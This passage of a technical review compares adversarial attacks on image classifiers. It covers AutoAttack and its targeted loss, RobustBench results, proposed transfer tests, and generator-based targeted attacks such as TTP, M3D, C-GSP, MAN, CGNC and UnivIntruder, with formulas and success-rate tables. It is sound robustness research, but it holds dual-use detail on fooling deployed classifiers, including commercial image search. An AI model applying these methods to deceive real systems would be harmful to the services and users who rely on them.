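$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit, $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest and $z_{\pi_4}$ the fourth. The attack tries to increase the loss. In the earlier malamute example, with logits of 12 for malamute, 10 for husky, −1 for airliner and 0 for everything else, the loss is −0.17 for husky and −1.08 for airliner. Once the loss rises above zero, the target class has a higher logit than the correct class, so the predicted label must be wrong, even if a third class has the highest logit.

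The denominator keeps the ratio above the same however the logits are scaled. Cross-entropy lacks this protection. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves all the labels unchanged but pushes the probability of the correct class so close to one that the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero. When that happens, plain PGD fails and the classifier looks robust even if it isn't.

Croce and Hein had two reasons for using target classes. The untargeted version of FAB computes gradients for every class at each step, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes, while the targeted version needs only the boundary between the correct class and one other. Targeting specific classes also found more errors. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons.

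One of those comparisons used an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier with a cap of 4. The classifier labelled 63.4% of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, 32.0% under the untargeted attack and 27.7% under the targeted one. Combining all four attacks lowered its accuracy only to 27.6%. Some of the difference between the targeted and untargeted results may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five random restarts.

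AutoAttack concentrates on the wrong classes that the classifier scores as likely, which is where Ozbulak and colleagues found that most untargeted transfers end up. Anyone who considers mistaking one dog breed for another harmless will find that its scores understate the classifier's robustness.

### The best defended ImageNet classifiers

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one particular defence, because developers could otherwise tailor a defence to AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet entries, all tested with a cap of 4. The top entry, a Swin-L transformer with a modification called MeanSparse, had 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images. The average robust accuracy was 46.69%. On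 unaltered images, the defended models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than undefended models of the same architecture.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported 71.0% under AutoAttack with the same cap, which is higher than the leaderboard's top entry. Their model was a vision transformer with a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion web images.

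In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues rechecked four strong defended classifiers on one random sample of 1,000 validation images (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026).

| Classifier | Unaltered images | 100-step PGD, cap 4 | AutoAttack, cap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
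| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Robust accuracy counts ordinary mistakes as failures. Swin-L mislabelled 20.3% of the images before any attack, and AutoAttack raised the error rate by 17.4 points, so the attack succeeded on about 22% of the images that the classifier had got right. AutoAttack also found errors that 100 steps of PGD had missed, on 1.6% to 4.3% of the images. With 1,000 images, each score is uncertain by about three points either way.

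### The 2026 proposal for transfer tests

AutoAttack is largely a white-box test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* proposes a different standard for transfer attacks. It objects to the common practice of measuring untargeted transfer with perturbations of up to 16, because changes that large can damage the image enough to make many networks err, whether or not they share a weakness. As evidence, it reports that plain PGD averaged 6.2% with an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 78.5% with an adversarially trained Swin-B, on slightly different sets of victims.

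The paper proposes untargeted transfer with a cap of 4 as the primary test and targeted transfer with a cap of 16 as a second test, since damage to the image alone is unlikely to produce one particular class. It also tried targeted transfer with a cap of 4 but considers it too strict. It compared seven attacks on 500 of the NIPS contest images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and three undefended victims (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B). The table gives average success rates for plain PGD and for two attacks designed to transfer, including OPS, the strongest of the seven.

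| Goal and cap | PGD | AWT | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 16 | 6.2% | 50.2% | 71.9% |
| Untargeted, 4 (primary test) | 2.8% | 8.1% | 14.3% |
| Targeted, 16 (second test) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Targeted, 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

In the last row, OPS reached the target class on four of the 500 images against ConvNeXt-B and on none against the other two victims. The other six attacks never succeeded. Nearly every attack scores zero on this test, so it can't rank them, which is a good reason not to use it.

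The targeted rates are probably too low, however, because every attack in these experiments ran for only 10 steps and targeted attacks converge slowly. With a cap of 16, AWT reached the target class on just 13.6% of images even on its own surrogate, so its zero success rate on transfer reflects poor optimisation as well as poor transfer. OPS and PGD succeeded on 95% or more of images on the surrogate with caps of both 4 and 16, so their results show the loss in transfer more clearly. The near-zero rates at a cap of 4 are good evidence that short attacks rarely succeed, but longer ones might do better.

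The smaller cap addresses the worry about damaged images but not the problem of near misses, since an untargeted attack with a cap of 4 may still succeed by making the classifier mistake one dog breed for another.

### What each measure can establish

A high targeted success rate is conclusive evidence against a defence, because the attacker can control the label, but a low rate is much weaker evidence for it. The attack may have stopped too early, as in the logit pairing dispute, or the classifier may be hard to push towards a randomly chosen class but easy to push towards a more likely one.

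Robust accuracy under an untargeted white-box attack counts every kind of error, but it is only an upper bound, because a better attack may find more errors. It also counts a malamute mislabeled as a husky the same as one mislabeled as an airliner. Researchers could sort the wrong labels by WordNet group, as Ozbulak and colleagues did, to see how many were near misses. With AutoAttack, this would still not show whether an attacker could have reached a distant class, because its targeted attacks aim only at the nine most likely wrong classes.

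Transfer rates can be useful for ranking attacks or revealing weaknesses that classifiers share, but they are a poor measure of a defence. With a cap of 4, untargeted PGD from ResNet-50 fooled Swin-B on only 3.6% of images, so by that number alone Swin-B would look very robust, even though it had no defence.

None of these measures tests whether a classifier distinguishes between classes the way people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images to which pairs of defended classifiers confidently assigned different labels, such as "lion" and "race car", and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On average, 17 other defended classifiers agreed with a participant's choice 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A classifier's labels can therefore be stable under small perturbations even if it confuses classes that most people would tell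 apart.

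## The case for training one attacker per target class

Naseer and colleagues think per-image attacks transfer badly because they rely on the class boundaries of one surrogate. A class-specific attacker has to get tens of thousands of different photographs assigned to the same class, so a perturbation that works on only one of them is of little use. They think the attacker instead learns a pattern that belongs to the class itself and that other classifiers should also recognise.

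This argument combines two claims. The first is that training on many source images produces perturbations that transfer better. The second, which has weaker evidence, is that the attacker should imitate real images of the target class, not just raise the target's score on the surrogate. Naseer and colleagues make both claims and criticise earlier generators and per-image attacks for relying on the surrogate's class boundaries.

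### The generators before TTP

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a separate network for each target class. The classifier under attack stays frozen, but gradients pass through it to the attacking network, which learns to minimise

$$\beta\,L_2(x', x) + L_2\big(f(x'),\, r(f(x), t)\big)$$

where $L_2$ measures distance, $f$ gives the classifier's probabilities and $\beta$ sets how much visible change matters. The function $r$ raises the target's probability to 1.5 times the highest one and rescales the total to one. For the malamute photograph described earlier, with "airliner" as the target class, the network would aim for about 57% airliner, 38% malamute and 5% husky. Keeping the other classes in their original order is meant to keep the changes to the image small.

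Baluja and Fischer trained 20 networks on ImageNet, with five designs for each of four target classes (binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra). They tested transfer on small classifiers of handwritten digits, where the attacks succeeded 82.5% of the time on the classifier used in training but 8% to 29% of the time on four others, including one with the same architecture. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rate from 16% to 35% on one unseen classifier and from 29% to 64% on the other. An attacker trained on many images can therefore still overfit to a single classifier.

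These networks also had no fixed perturbation budget. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (GAP), Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) set one by scaling the generator's output to the budget before adding it to the image. Their loss is the logarithm of the cross-entropy for the target class. Taking the logarithm keeps the gradient from fading as the target's probability approaches one, as it would with ordinary cross-entropy, so images already classified as the target continue to influence training.

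GAP has two versions. One generates a separate perturbation for each source image, while the other generates a single universal perturbation from a fixed noise pattern and adds it to every image. In white-box attacks on Inception-v3 with a perturbation cap of 10, averaged over ten random target classes, the first version succeeded 89.1% of the time and the universal version 52.0%. The universal result fits the argument for class-specific attackers well, because a single pattern that makes the classifier assign half of all images to the target class can't depend much on the details of any one photograph. The patterns also visibly resembled the target class. But this was a white-box test, so it doesn't show that they would work on other classifiers.

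*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), an earlier paper by Naseer's group, introduced the CDA attack, also called CD-AP. Its generator outputs the attacked image instead of a perturbation. Its loss, a "relativistic" cross-entropy, depends on the difference between the classifier's outputs for the attacked and source images. The aim was to train a generator on one kind of image, such as paintings, and use it to attack another, such as photographs.

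The new loss seems to have made little difference to targeted success. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, CDA reached 73.6% and GAP 71.7%. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, also found that cross-entropy losses perform similarly in targeted attacks when the training setup is the same.

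### How TTP works

Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP), a 2021 method by Naseer and colleagues, changes the generator's training objective. Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of source images and a batch of real images of the target class. Make an altered copy of each source image by randomly rotating it, cropping and resizing it, flipping it, changing its colours or turning it grey.
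2. Pass the source images and their copies through the generator, which outputs a complete image for each, with no limit on the changes.
3. Blur each output slightly and clip it to the perturbation budget.
4. Feed the attacked images, the attacked copies and the target-class images to the frozen surrogate.
5. Compute three losses from the surrogate's outputs and update the generator's weights.

Step 3 is

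$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x + \epsilon,\ \max(W * G(x),\ x - \epsilon))\big)$$

where $G$ is the generator, $W$ is a Gaussian blur over 3 by 3 pixels and the outer clip keeps values in the valid range. The rest of the formula clips to the budget in the same way as the iterative attack. The blur discourages fine-grained noise, and because it comes before the clipping, it cannot push a value past the budget.

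The first loss compares attacked images with target-class images using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let $p'_{ij}$ be the probability that the surrogate gives class $j$ for attacked image $i$, and $q_{ij}$ the corresponding probability for target-class image $i$. For a batch of $N$ images,

$$D_{KL}(P'\|Q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} p'_{ij}\log\frac{p'_{ij}}{q_{ij}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = D_{KL}(P'\|Q) + D_{KL}(Q\|P')$$

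The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. It changes when they swap places, so the loss adds both directions.

Cross-entropy rewards the generator only for raising the target-class probability, whereas this loss rewards it for reproducing the surrogate's typical response to real photographs of the target class, including the probability given to other classes. Suppose the surrogate gives a real photograph of a snowmobile 90% "snowmobile" and 10% "dogsled". Cross-entropy is lower for an attacked image at 99.9% "snowmobile" than for one at 90%. The matching loss is zero when the attacked image also gets 90% and 10%, and rises to about 0.47 at 99.9% and 0.1%.

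The second loss, $\mathcal{L}^{aug}$, applies the same formula to the attacked copies. Naseer and colleagues reason that a victim processes an image differently from the surrogate, so a pattern that still works after rotation, cropping and colour changes is more likely to work on a different network.

The third loss, $\mathcal{L}^{sim}$, compares how the images in a batch relate to one another. For the source images, TTP computes the cosine similarity between the surrogate's outputs for each attacked image and each attacked copy. For the target class, it computes the similarity between each pair of real images. A softmax turns each row of similarities into probabilities, and the loss is the KL divergence between the two sets, again in both directions. The generator minimises $\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}^{aug} + \mathcal{L}^{sim}$, with equal weights.

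Naseer and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 epochs (complete passes through the source images), using 50,000 random ImageNet training images as sources and 1,300 images of the target class. The choice of source images mattered little. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, replacing the photographs with paintings lowered the success rate on VGG-19 by five points but raised it on DenseNet-121 by three.

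Naseer and colleagues describe TTP as independent of class boundaries. That is only partly true when the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, because TTP then matches the classifier's scores for the 1,000 classes. If the surrogate were completely certain about every target-class image, $D_{KL}(Q\|P')$ would equal the cross-entropy for the target class. The description fits better when the surrogate is MoCo, a network trained without labels, whose outputs are general visual features. Generators trained on MoCo with TTP's losses transferred better than GAP and CDA generators, which depend on a classification layer.

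### What each part of TTP adds

Naseer and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of TTP using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a difficult victim, a VGG-16 trained on "stylised" images whose original textures had been replaced, so that it relied more on shape. The first matching loss alone achieved more than twice the success rate of GAP and CDA. Adding the blur improved the rate further, the augmented copies produced a large gain, and neighbourhood matching increased it again. After one epoch of training, TTP already outperformed GAP and CDA generators trained for 20.

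They give exact figures for the augmented copies, averaged over ten target classes:

| Training of the generator | Ordinary VGG-16 | Stylised VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no augmented copies | 63.5% | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50, with augmented copies | 78.8% | 30.3% |
| Four ResNets, with augmented copies | 89.1% | 53.6% |

Neighbourhood matching also uses the copies, so it may account for part of the gain between the first two rows. Training against four networks of the same family removed about the same share of remaining failures as the copies did on the ordinary victim, and it helped considerably more than they did on the stylised one.

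The ablation probably overstates how much imitating the target class matters on ordinary victims. In *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022) trained a similar generator with plain cross-entropy and the same kind of blur, against one fixed ResNet-50. It came within about two points of TTP's published results on three of four ordinary victims and fell seven points short on VGG-19. On a stylised ResNet-50, it reached 24.2% against TTP's 30.2%. It also beat the published GAP results by 10 to 17 points on the ordinary victims, although GAP also used a form of cross-entropy. The blur and other training details may therefore explain much of TTP's lead over GAP.

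### Training against classifiers that disagree

The cross-entropy generator was only a baseline for M3D, the method that Zhao, Chu and colleagues proposed. M3D starts from the observation that an attack which succeeds on the surrogate can fail on the victim only if the two classifiers disagree about the attacked image. The attacker doesn't know the victim, but can try to produce images on which no two good classifiers disagree. In simplified form, their bound is

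$$\text{error on victim} \le \text{error on surrogate} + \max_{h,h'}\,\text{disagreement}(h, h') + \Omega$$

where "error" means failing to produce the target class, $h$ and $h'$ range over classifiers that perform well on unaltered images, and $\Omega$ is a small term for estimating the errors from a finite sample.

To search for disagreement, M3D trains two classifiers together with the generator. Both start from pretrained weights and have the same architecture. Training alternates between two updates:

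- With the generator fixed, the classifiers learn to disagree as much as possible on attacked images while still labelling unaltered images correctly.
- With the classifiers fixed, the generator learns to make both of them output the target class and to reduce their disagreement.

The generator minimises $\mathcal{L}_a + \mathcal{L}_d$, and the classifiers minimise $\mathcal{L}_c - \mathcal{L}_d$. Here $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the cross-entropy towards the target class, $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the ordinary classification loss on unaltered images, and $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classifiers' outputs, averaged over the images.

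Zhao, Chu and colleagues separated the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a second classifier. All the surrogates below start from ResNet-50, and the rates are averages over ten target classes.

| Victim | One fixed surrogate | Two trainable surrogates | Two trained to disagree (M3D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 71.3% | 76.9% | 92.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.7% | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.4% | 79.5% | 93.9% |
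| WideResNet-50 | 78.9% | 80.2% | 93.9% |
| Stylised ResNet-50 | 24.2% | 31.5% | 65.4% |

Adding a second classifier improved results by a few points, and training the pair to disagree added another 9 to 16 points on ordinary victims and 34 points on the stylised one. The bound guarantees little in practice because it covers every good classifier, while M3D trains only two of the same design. But the results support the idea that overfitting to one surrogate is the main obstacle. They also weaken the case for imitation, because M3D outperformed TTP on all five victims without comparing attacked images with real images of the target class.

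### What the perturbations contain

If a class-specific attacker learns what a class looks like, its perturbation should be recognisable without the photograph. Yang and colleagues tested this by rescaling perturbations to the full pixel range and feeding them to classifiers on their own. The classifier confidently assigned a generator's perturbation to the target class, but treated one from MIM, an early per-image attack, as noise. Perturbations from a generator trained on Inception-v3 also worked on other classifiers. But MIM is weak at targeted transfer, so the contrast may not hold for better per-image attacks.

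Zhao, Chu and colleagues repeated the test with TTP and M3D. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP's perturbations alone produced the target class 40.7% of the time on ResNet-50, 34.0% on DenseNet-121 and 25.0% on VGG-19. The corresponding rates for M3D were 54.6%, 53.7% and 45.6%. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, TTP's rate was 75.1% on VGG-19 but only about 10% on the other two networks. Evidently, a generator can learn a pattern that its surrogate classifies as the target class but most other networks do not.

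Naseer and colleagues trained generators for the class "snowmobile" on two networks from the same family. The patterns learned from DenseNet-121 emphasised the vehicle's blades, while those from DenseNet-169 emphasised pine trees in the background. Both are common in photographs of snowmobiles, but a victim network may rely on one much more than the other. This suggests that training against several networks helps because it forces the generator to include more of these cues.

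### Feature discriminators and guiding images

*Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps TTP's two-way matching of class probabilities and adds a second, small network called the feature discriminator. This network learns to tell the intermediate features of real target-class images from those of attacked images, while the generator learns to fool it. Training also deletes random squares of the perturbation so that the generator can't concentrate the pattern in one part of the image. In the paper's ablation, matching class probabilities alone gave the lowest success rates, adding the feature discriminator improved them substantially, and deleting squares improved them further.

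They tested three target classes (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog). With VGG-19 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, their generators reached 95.1% and TTP reached 41.2%. But ODI-MI-TI, a per-image attack that varies its input by rendering the image onto three-dimensional objects during optimisation, reached 72.8%. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same victim, ODI-MI-TI and TTP tied at about 79%. So good targeted transfer does not require training on many source images, and a per-image attack can reduce overfitting by other means.

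Another way to supply information about the target class is to give the generator an example. In Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, the generator receives a "guiding image" of the target class along with the source image. A component called the semantic injection module resizes the guiding image to fit a layer of the generator, then uses convolutions to compute a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$ from it. These adjust the layer's features $f$:

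$$f_{\text{new}} = (1 + \alpha)\,f + \beta$$

The guiding image can strengthen, weaken or replace features at each location. One loss pulls the surrogate's logits for the attacked image towards those for the guiding image and keeps them a minimum distance from those for the source image. The other loss does much the same with intermediate features, which it compares by cosine similarity.

Li and colleagues trained generators for the same three target classes. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, their attack had an average success rate of 61.5% over ten classifiers, including the surrogate, compared with 42.6% for TTP. On the three vision transformers among them, the averages were 21.0% and 5.8%. The average was 16.5% with only the logit loss and 42.1% with only the feature loss, so the feature loss contributed more, but neither loss was enough alone.

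The choice of guiding image also mattered. For the great grey owl, a random image gave an average of 57.2%, while the better of two hand-picked images gave 65.1%. This suggests that the guiding image steers the attack, but also that the method's success depends partly on finding a representative photograph.

### UnivIntruder: a class described in words

All the class-specific ImageNet attackers so far used a surrogate trained on ImageNet, usually on the same data as the victim. UnivIntruder, the attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), instead uses only CLIP, a public network trained to match images with captions, and a public set of images that need not resemble the victim's training data. The attacker has to know the victim's class names but doesn't need its weights or training images.

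UnivIntruder has no generator. It optimises one universal perturbation for each target class, as follows.

1. Start with random noise and add it to a batch of public images.
2. Randomly change the scale, rotation and position of the attacked images.
3. Use CLIP to convert each attacked image and its unaltered version into vectors, and subtract the unaltered vector from the attacked one. The result shows the direction in which the perturbation moved the image.
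4. Do the same with text, subtracting the vector for the image's original label from the vector for the target class name and from the vectors for the other class names.
5. Adjust the perturbation so that the image moves in the direction of the target class name and not towards the others, clip it to the budget, and repeat.

Using directions reduces the influence of the public images' content. If the images were mostly street scenes, for example, the vectors would share street features unrelated to the perturbation, and subtraction would remove many of these features.

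The attack succeeded up to 85.1% of the time on ImageNet classifiers and up to 84% on commercial services such as image search. These figures are the best results on any single victim, so they aren't comparable with the averages reported for TTP or M3D. They are still probably the best evidence that some patterns represent a class across many different networks, because the attacker never used an ImageNet classifier and one fixed pattern had to work on every source image. When CLIP did not recognize a class name, as few as four example images per class could replace the text.

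### The cost of a new target class

Needing another training run for every new target class is an obvious drawback. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, describe the computation as substantial when an attacker wants to target many classes. They instead train a general attacker, which they can then fine-tune for a single class. The fine-tuned version outperformed earlier class-specific generators, so even an attacker who wants the best results on one class may not have to train one from scratch.

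Defenders of class-specific training reply that the attacker trains each generator only once. After that, each image takes a single forward pass through the generator, with no gradients and no access to the surrogate. Poursaeed and colleagues measured 0.28 milliseconds per image. Li and colleagues, using different hardware and generators, measured 3.0 milliseconds for CDA and 7.8 with semantic injection, compared with 543.5 for PGD. A universal perturbation like UnivIntruder's takes even less computation, since the attacker only adds it to the image.

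Training a TTP generator for 20 epochs produces two million attacked images, counting the augmented copies. This takes about as many gradient computations through the surrogate as running a 300-step per-image attack on 6,700 images. Using the generator to turn 50,000 photographs into "airliner" would therefore save a great deal of computation. But attacking the 1,000 NIPS contest images with their assigned targets would require training hundreds of generators, most of which would be used only once or twice.

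## The case for training one attacker for all classes

A general attacker replaces a thousand class-specific generators with a single one. The argument for this is mostly practical, but it also assumes that much of what a generator has to learn is the same for every target. Whether the target class is "airliner" or "goose", the generator must find the parts of the source image that matter, cover them with a suitable pattern and stay within the perturbation budget. Related classes also share features such as fur or wheels. A single network with enough capacity for a thousand classes could learn all this once and reuse it.

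### The Multi-target Adversarial Network

In 2019, Han, Dong and colleagues introduced the Multi-target Adversarial Network (MAN) in *Once a MAN*. They describe it as the first attack that can target many classes with a single model. They estimate that covering ImageNet's thousand classes takes 280,000 training steps with one shared generator and 120 million with a separate generator for each class.

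1. Draw source images and assign each one a random target class.
2. Pass each source image through an image encoder, which turns it into a stack of feature maps called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned feature appears at each position.
3. Write the target class as a one-hot vector, a list of 1,000 numbers with a 1 for the target and a 0 for every other class.
4. Merge the label with the image features.
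5. Pass the merged features through a decoder, which outputs the attacked image.
6. Feed the attacked image to the frozen surrogate, compute the loss and update the generator.

Han and colleagues tried two ways of merging the label in step 4. The concatenating version, MANc, copies the one-hot vector to every position in the image, appends the copies as 1,000 extra channels, and uses a convolution to shrink the stack back to its original size. Because the extra channels are constant across the image, they add a fixed amount to each channel (except at the edges), depending on the target class. The scaling version, MANr, passes the label through a small two-layer network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each channel, then multiplies each channel by its number.

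The loss is

$$-\log f_t(x') + \alpha\,\|x' - x\|_2$$

where the first term is the cross-entropy for the target class and the second keeps the attacked image close to the source image. A larger $\alpha$ gives fainter perturbations. Before testing, Han and colleagues rescaled every perturbation so that the root mean square of the change was 10 on the scale of 0 to 255. This is smaller than a cap of 16 allows on average, but individual pixel values can change by much more than 16.

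One generator was trained for all 1,000 classes and tested on 5,000 validation images, each with ten random targets. The table gives the targeted success rates of MANc, which did better than MANr on most of the other networks.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.2% | 66.8% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 98.1% | 55.4% |

One network of about 11 million parameters can evidently learn to make its surrogate output any of the 1,000 classes. The attack transfers fairly well within a family of networks, but hardly at all between families.

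Han and colleagues blame the number of categories in ImageNet for the poor transfer. But when they trained MANc for a single class, it transferred no better between families, reaching 0.9% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 and 3.6% in the other direction. MANr did do better with one class, with 20.5% from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 compared with 5.8% for all classes. These comparisons are rough because the single-class and 1,000-class tests used different targets. Still, MAN's main weakness seems to be overfitting to its surrogate, a weakness it shares with the early class-specific generators.

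The best evidence that training one network for several classes can improve transfer comes from CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues trained one version of MANr for a single target class and another for all ten, then compared the two on that single target. Both versions had the same number of training steps, so the ten-class version spent only a tenth of its training on that target. With ResNet-32 as the surrogate, the ten-class version still did better on all three victims: 67.7% against 58.7% on VGG-16, 82.2% against 75.7% on VGG-19, and 93.4% against 90.5% on ResNet-14. Han and colleagues suggest that competition between the targets pushes the generator towards more general features.

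Covering every class also makes the attack more useful for adversarial training. Han and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on images from different generators, then attacked it with MIM. Under the strongest attack, its accuracy was 63.4% after training on images from one GAP generator, 79.1% with ten GAP generators (one per class), and 81.1% with a single MANc generator.

### C-GSP

Yang and colleagues kept the idea of concatenating the label but changed how the generator receives the target and how it limits the perturbation. The training step of their attack, C-GSP, is as follows.

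1. Draw 32 source images and 32 random target classes.
2. Pass each one-hot label through a mapping network, which consists of a few fully connected layers and a normalisation layer. It outputs a vector that represents the target class.
3. Encode the source image into feature maps, copy the target vector to every position and append it as extra channels.
4. Decode the combined features into a raw output $g$ and convert it into a perturbation with $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \tanh(g)$.
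5. Add the perturbation to the source image, compute the surrogate's cross-entropy for the target class, and update the generator and the mapping network together.

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so multiplying its output by the budget keeps the perturbation within the budget. With a budget of 16, a raw output of 0.5 becomes a change of 7.4, an output of 2 becomes 15.4 and an output of 3 becomes 15.9. Earlier generators clipped the raw output instead. Once a raw output is past the budget, small changes to it have no effect on the clipped result, so the gradient is zero and the generator gets no signal during training to bring the value back. With tanh, the gradient gets small but doesn't vanish.

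Yang and colleagues also blur the perturbation during training, so that the generator can adapt to the blur. When they blurred the output of the class-specific CDA generators only after training, the white-box success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 94.2% to 69.7%.

The generator is an autoencoder that starts from the source image. Yang and colleagues also tried BigGAN, a network designed to create images from random noise, but its attacks were very weak even in the white-box setting. Training the autoencoder on noise instead of photographs failed similarly. Apparently, a general attacker can't learn its patterns from the surrogate's gradients alone and needs to train on a wide variety of real images.

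### Why success falls with more classes

C-GSP's main problem is that its success rate falls as one generator handles more classes. When Yang and colleagues varied the number of target classes, the success rate held steady for moderate numbers and then declined, on both Inception-v3 and VGG-16. They attribute the decline to the generator's limited capacity and to the difficulty of getting the training loss to converge.

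Another possible cause is too little training per class, because giving every source image a random target splits the training across all classes. MAN trained for 280,000 steps with 32 images each, which is about 9 million attacked images, or 9,000 per class. The single-class versions trained on 3.8 million images for their one target, over 400 times as many.

Fang and colleagues found that, even with eight targets, using only a quarter of the ImageNet training set lowered the average success rate from 40.5% to 25.7% for C-GSP and from 58.4% to 37.9% for their own attack. To test a generator's capacity, researchers would have to lengthen training in proportion to the number of classes. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the generator was too small or had too little training on each class.

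### Splitting the classes into groups

Yang and colleagues address this by training 10 to 20 generators for ImageNet, each for a different group of classes. They wanted each group to contain dissimilar classes because they expected similar targets to interfere with one another.

To measure similarity, they used the last layer of the surrogate, which holds one vector of weights for each class. Classes that the surrogate treats as similar tend to have similar vectors. They then drew groups with a determinantal point process, a random procedure that favours variety. If $L$ is a matrix of the similarities between classes, the probability of drawing a group $S$ of a given size is

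$$P(S) \propto \det(L_S)$$

where $L_S$ contains only the rows and columns for the classes in $S$. For two classes with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 therefore gets a weight of 0.19, and a pair with a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.99, so the dissimilar pair is about five times as likely. In practice the procedure picks the classes one at a time, and after each pick it lowers the chances of classes that resemble the ones already in the group.

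With 120 dog breeds and 20 groups, each group must contain six breeds on average, which limits how varied the groups can be. If the groups are drawn one after another, the last one gets whatever is left.

Yang and colleagues found that a generator trained for similar classes converged to a worse loss and transferred less well than one trained for dissimilar classes. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Any Target Can be Offense*, using a simpler method. They started from a random class and repeatedly added the class with the lowest average similarity to those already chosen. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the victim, this selection raised the success rate on the training classes by 16.5 points over a random choice.

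Neither result proves that similar classes interfere with one another inside the generator, because the choice of classes changes the test as well as the training. A group of dissimilar classes contains fewer dog breeds, and a dog breed may be a hard target for any attack because the victim model can predict many similar breeds instead. A more convincing test would target the same class with two generators, one trained alongside similar classes and the other alongside dissimilar ones.

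The split makes 1,000 targets feasible. C-GSP, with 20 generators covering 50 classes each, achieved success rates of 22.9% to 37.4% on the contest's assigned targets across six victim models. But using 20 generators departs from the original idea of one attacker for all classes, and later methods have tried to cover more classes with each generator.

### Describing the target class in words

A one-hot label contains no information about what a class looks like. "Malamute" is as far from "Siberian husky" as from "airliner", so the generator has to learn everything about each class through the surrogate's gradients. CGNC, an attack by Fang and colleagues, replaces the label with a text description. It inserts the class name into the phrase "a photo of a …" and converts it into 512 numbers with the text encoder of CLIP, which UnivIntruder also uses. CLIP learned from captioned images, so these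 numbers partly reflect how the class looks.

The description enters the generator in two places. In the encoder, a small network first condenses the 512 numbers to 16, and the generator then appends these to the image features as extra channels, repeating this at several resolutions. In the decoder, the full description enters through cross-attention:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

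Here $Q$ comes from the image features, $K$ and $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. The image features determine how the network uses the text, so the same description can have different effects on different images. The output passes through tanh, as in C-GSP, and the loss is again cross-entropy.

Fang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and eight target classes. The table gives averages over four victim models (VGG-16, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-201).

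| Input for the target class | Without cross-attention | With cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 57.4% | 54.7% |
| CLIP text | 59.2% | 65.4% |

Adding text raises the success rate by less than 2 points without cross-attention and by almost 11 points with it, but cross-attention on its own slightly reduces it. Removing the small network that condenses the text lowers the full attack's success rate to 53.2%, below the rate with plain labels.

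Even without text or cross-attention, CGNC beat C-GSP by an average of 10 points on the same four victims. Yang and colleagues' figures for C-GSP average 47.4%, 18 points below the full CGNC. More than half of the improvement therefore came from other changes to the generator or its training, such as appending the target at several resolutions.

The size of the overall improvement also depends on whose figures for C-GSP are right. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Yang and colleagues, who developed C-GSP, reported 66.9% on Inception-v4 and 66.6% on Inception-ResNet-v2, while Fang and colleagues list 46.6% and 36.7% for the same attack. CGNC averaged 52.8% over six victims, so it leads C-GSP by about 10 points using Fang's figures and by under 2 points using Yang's. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the lead is 18 points using Fang's figures and 11 using Yang's.

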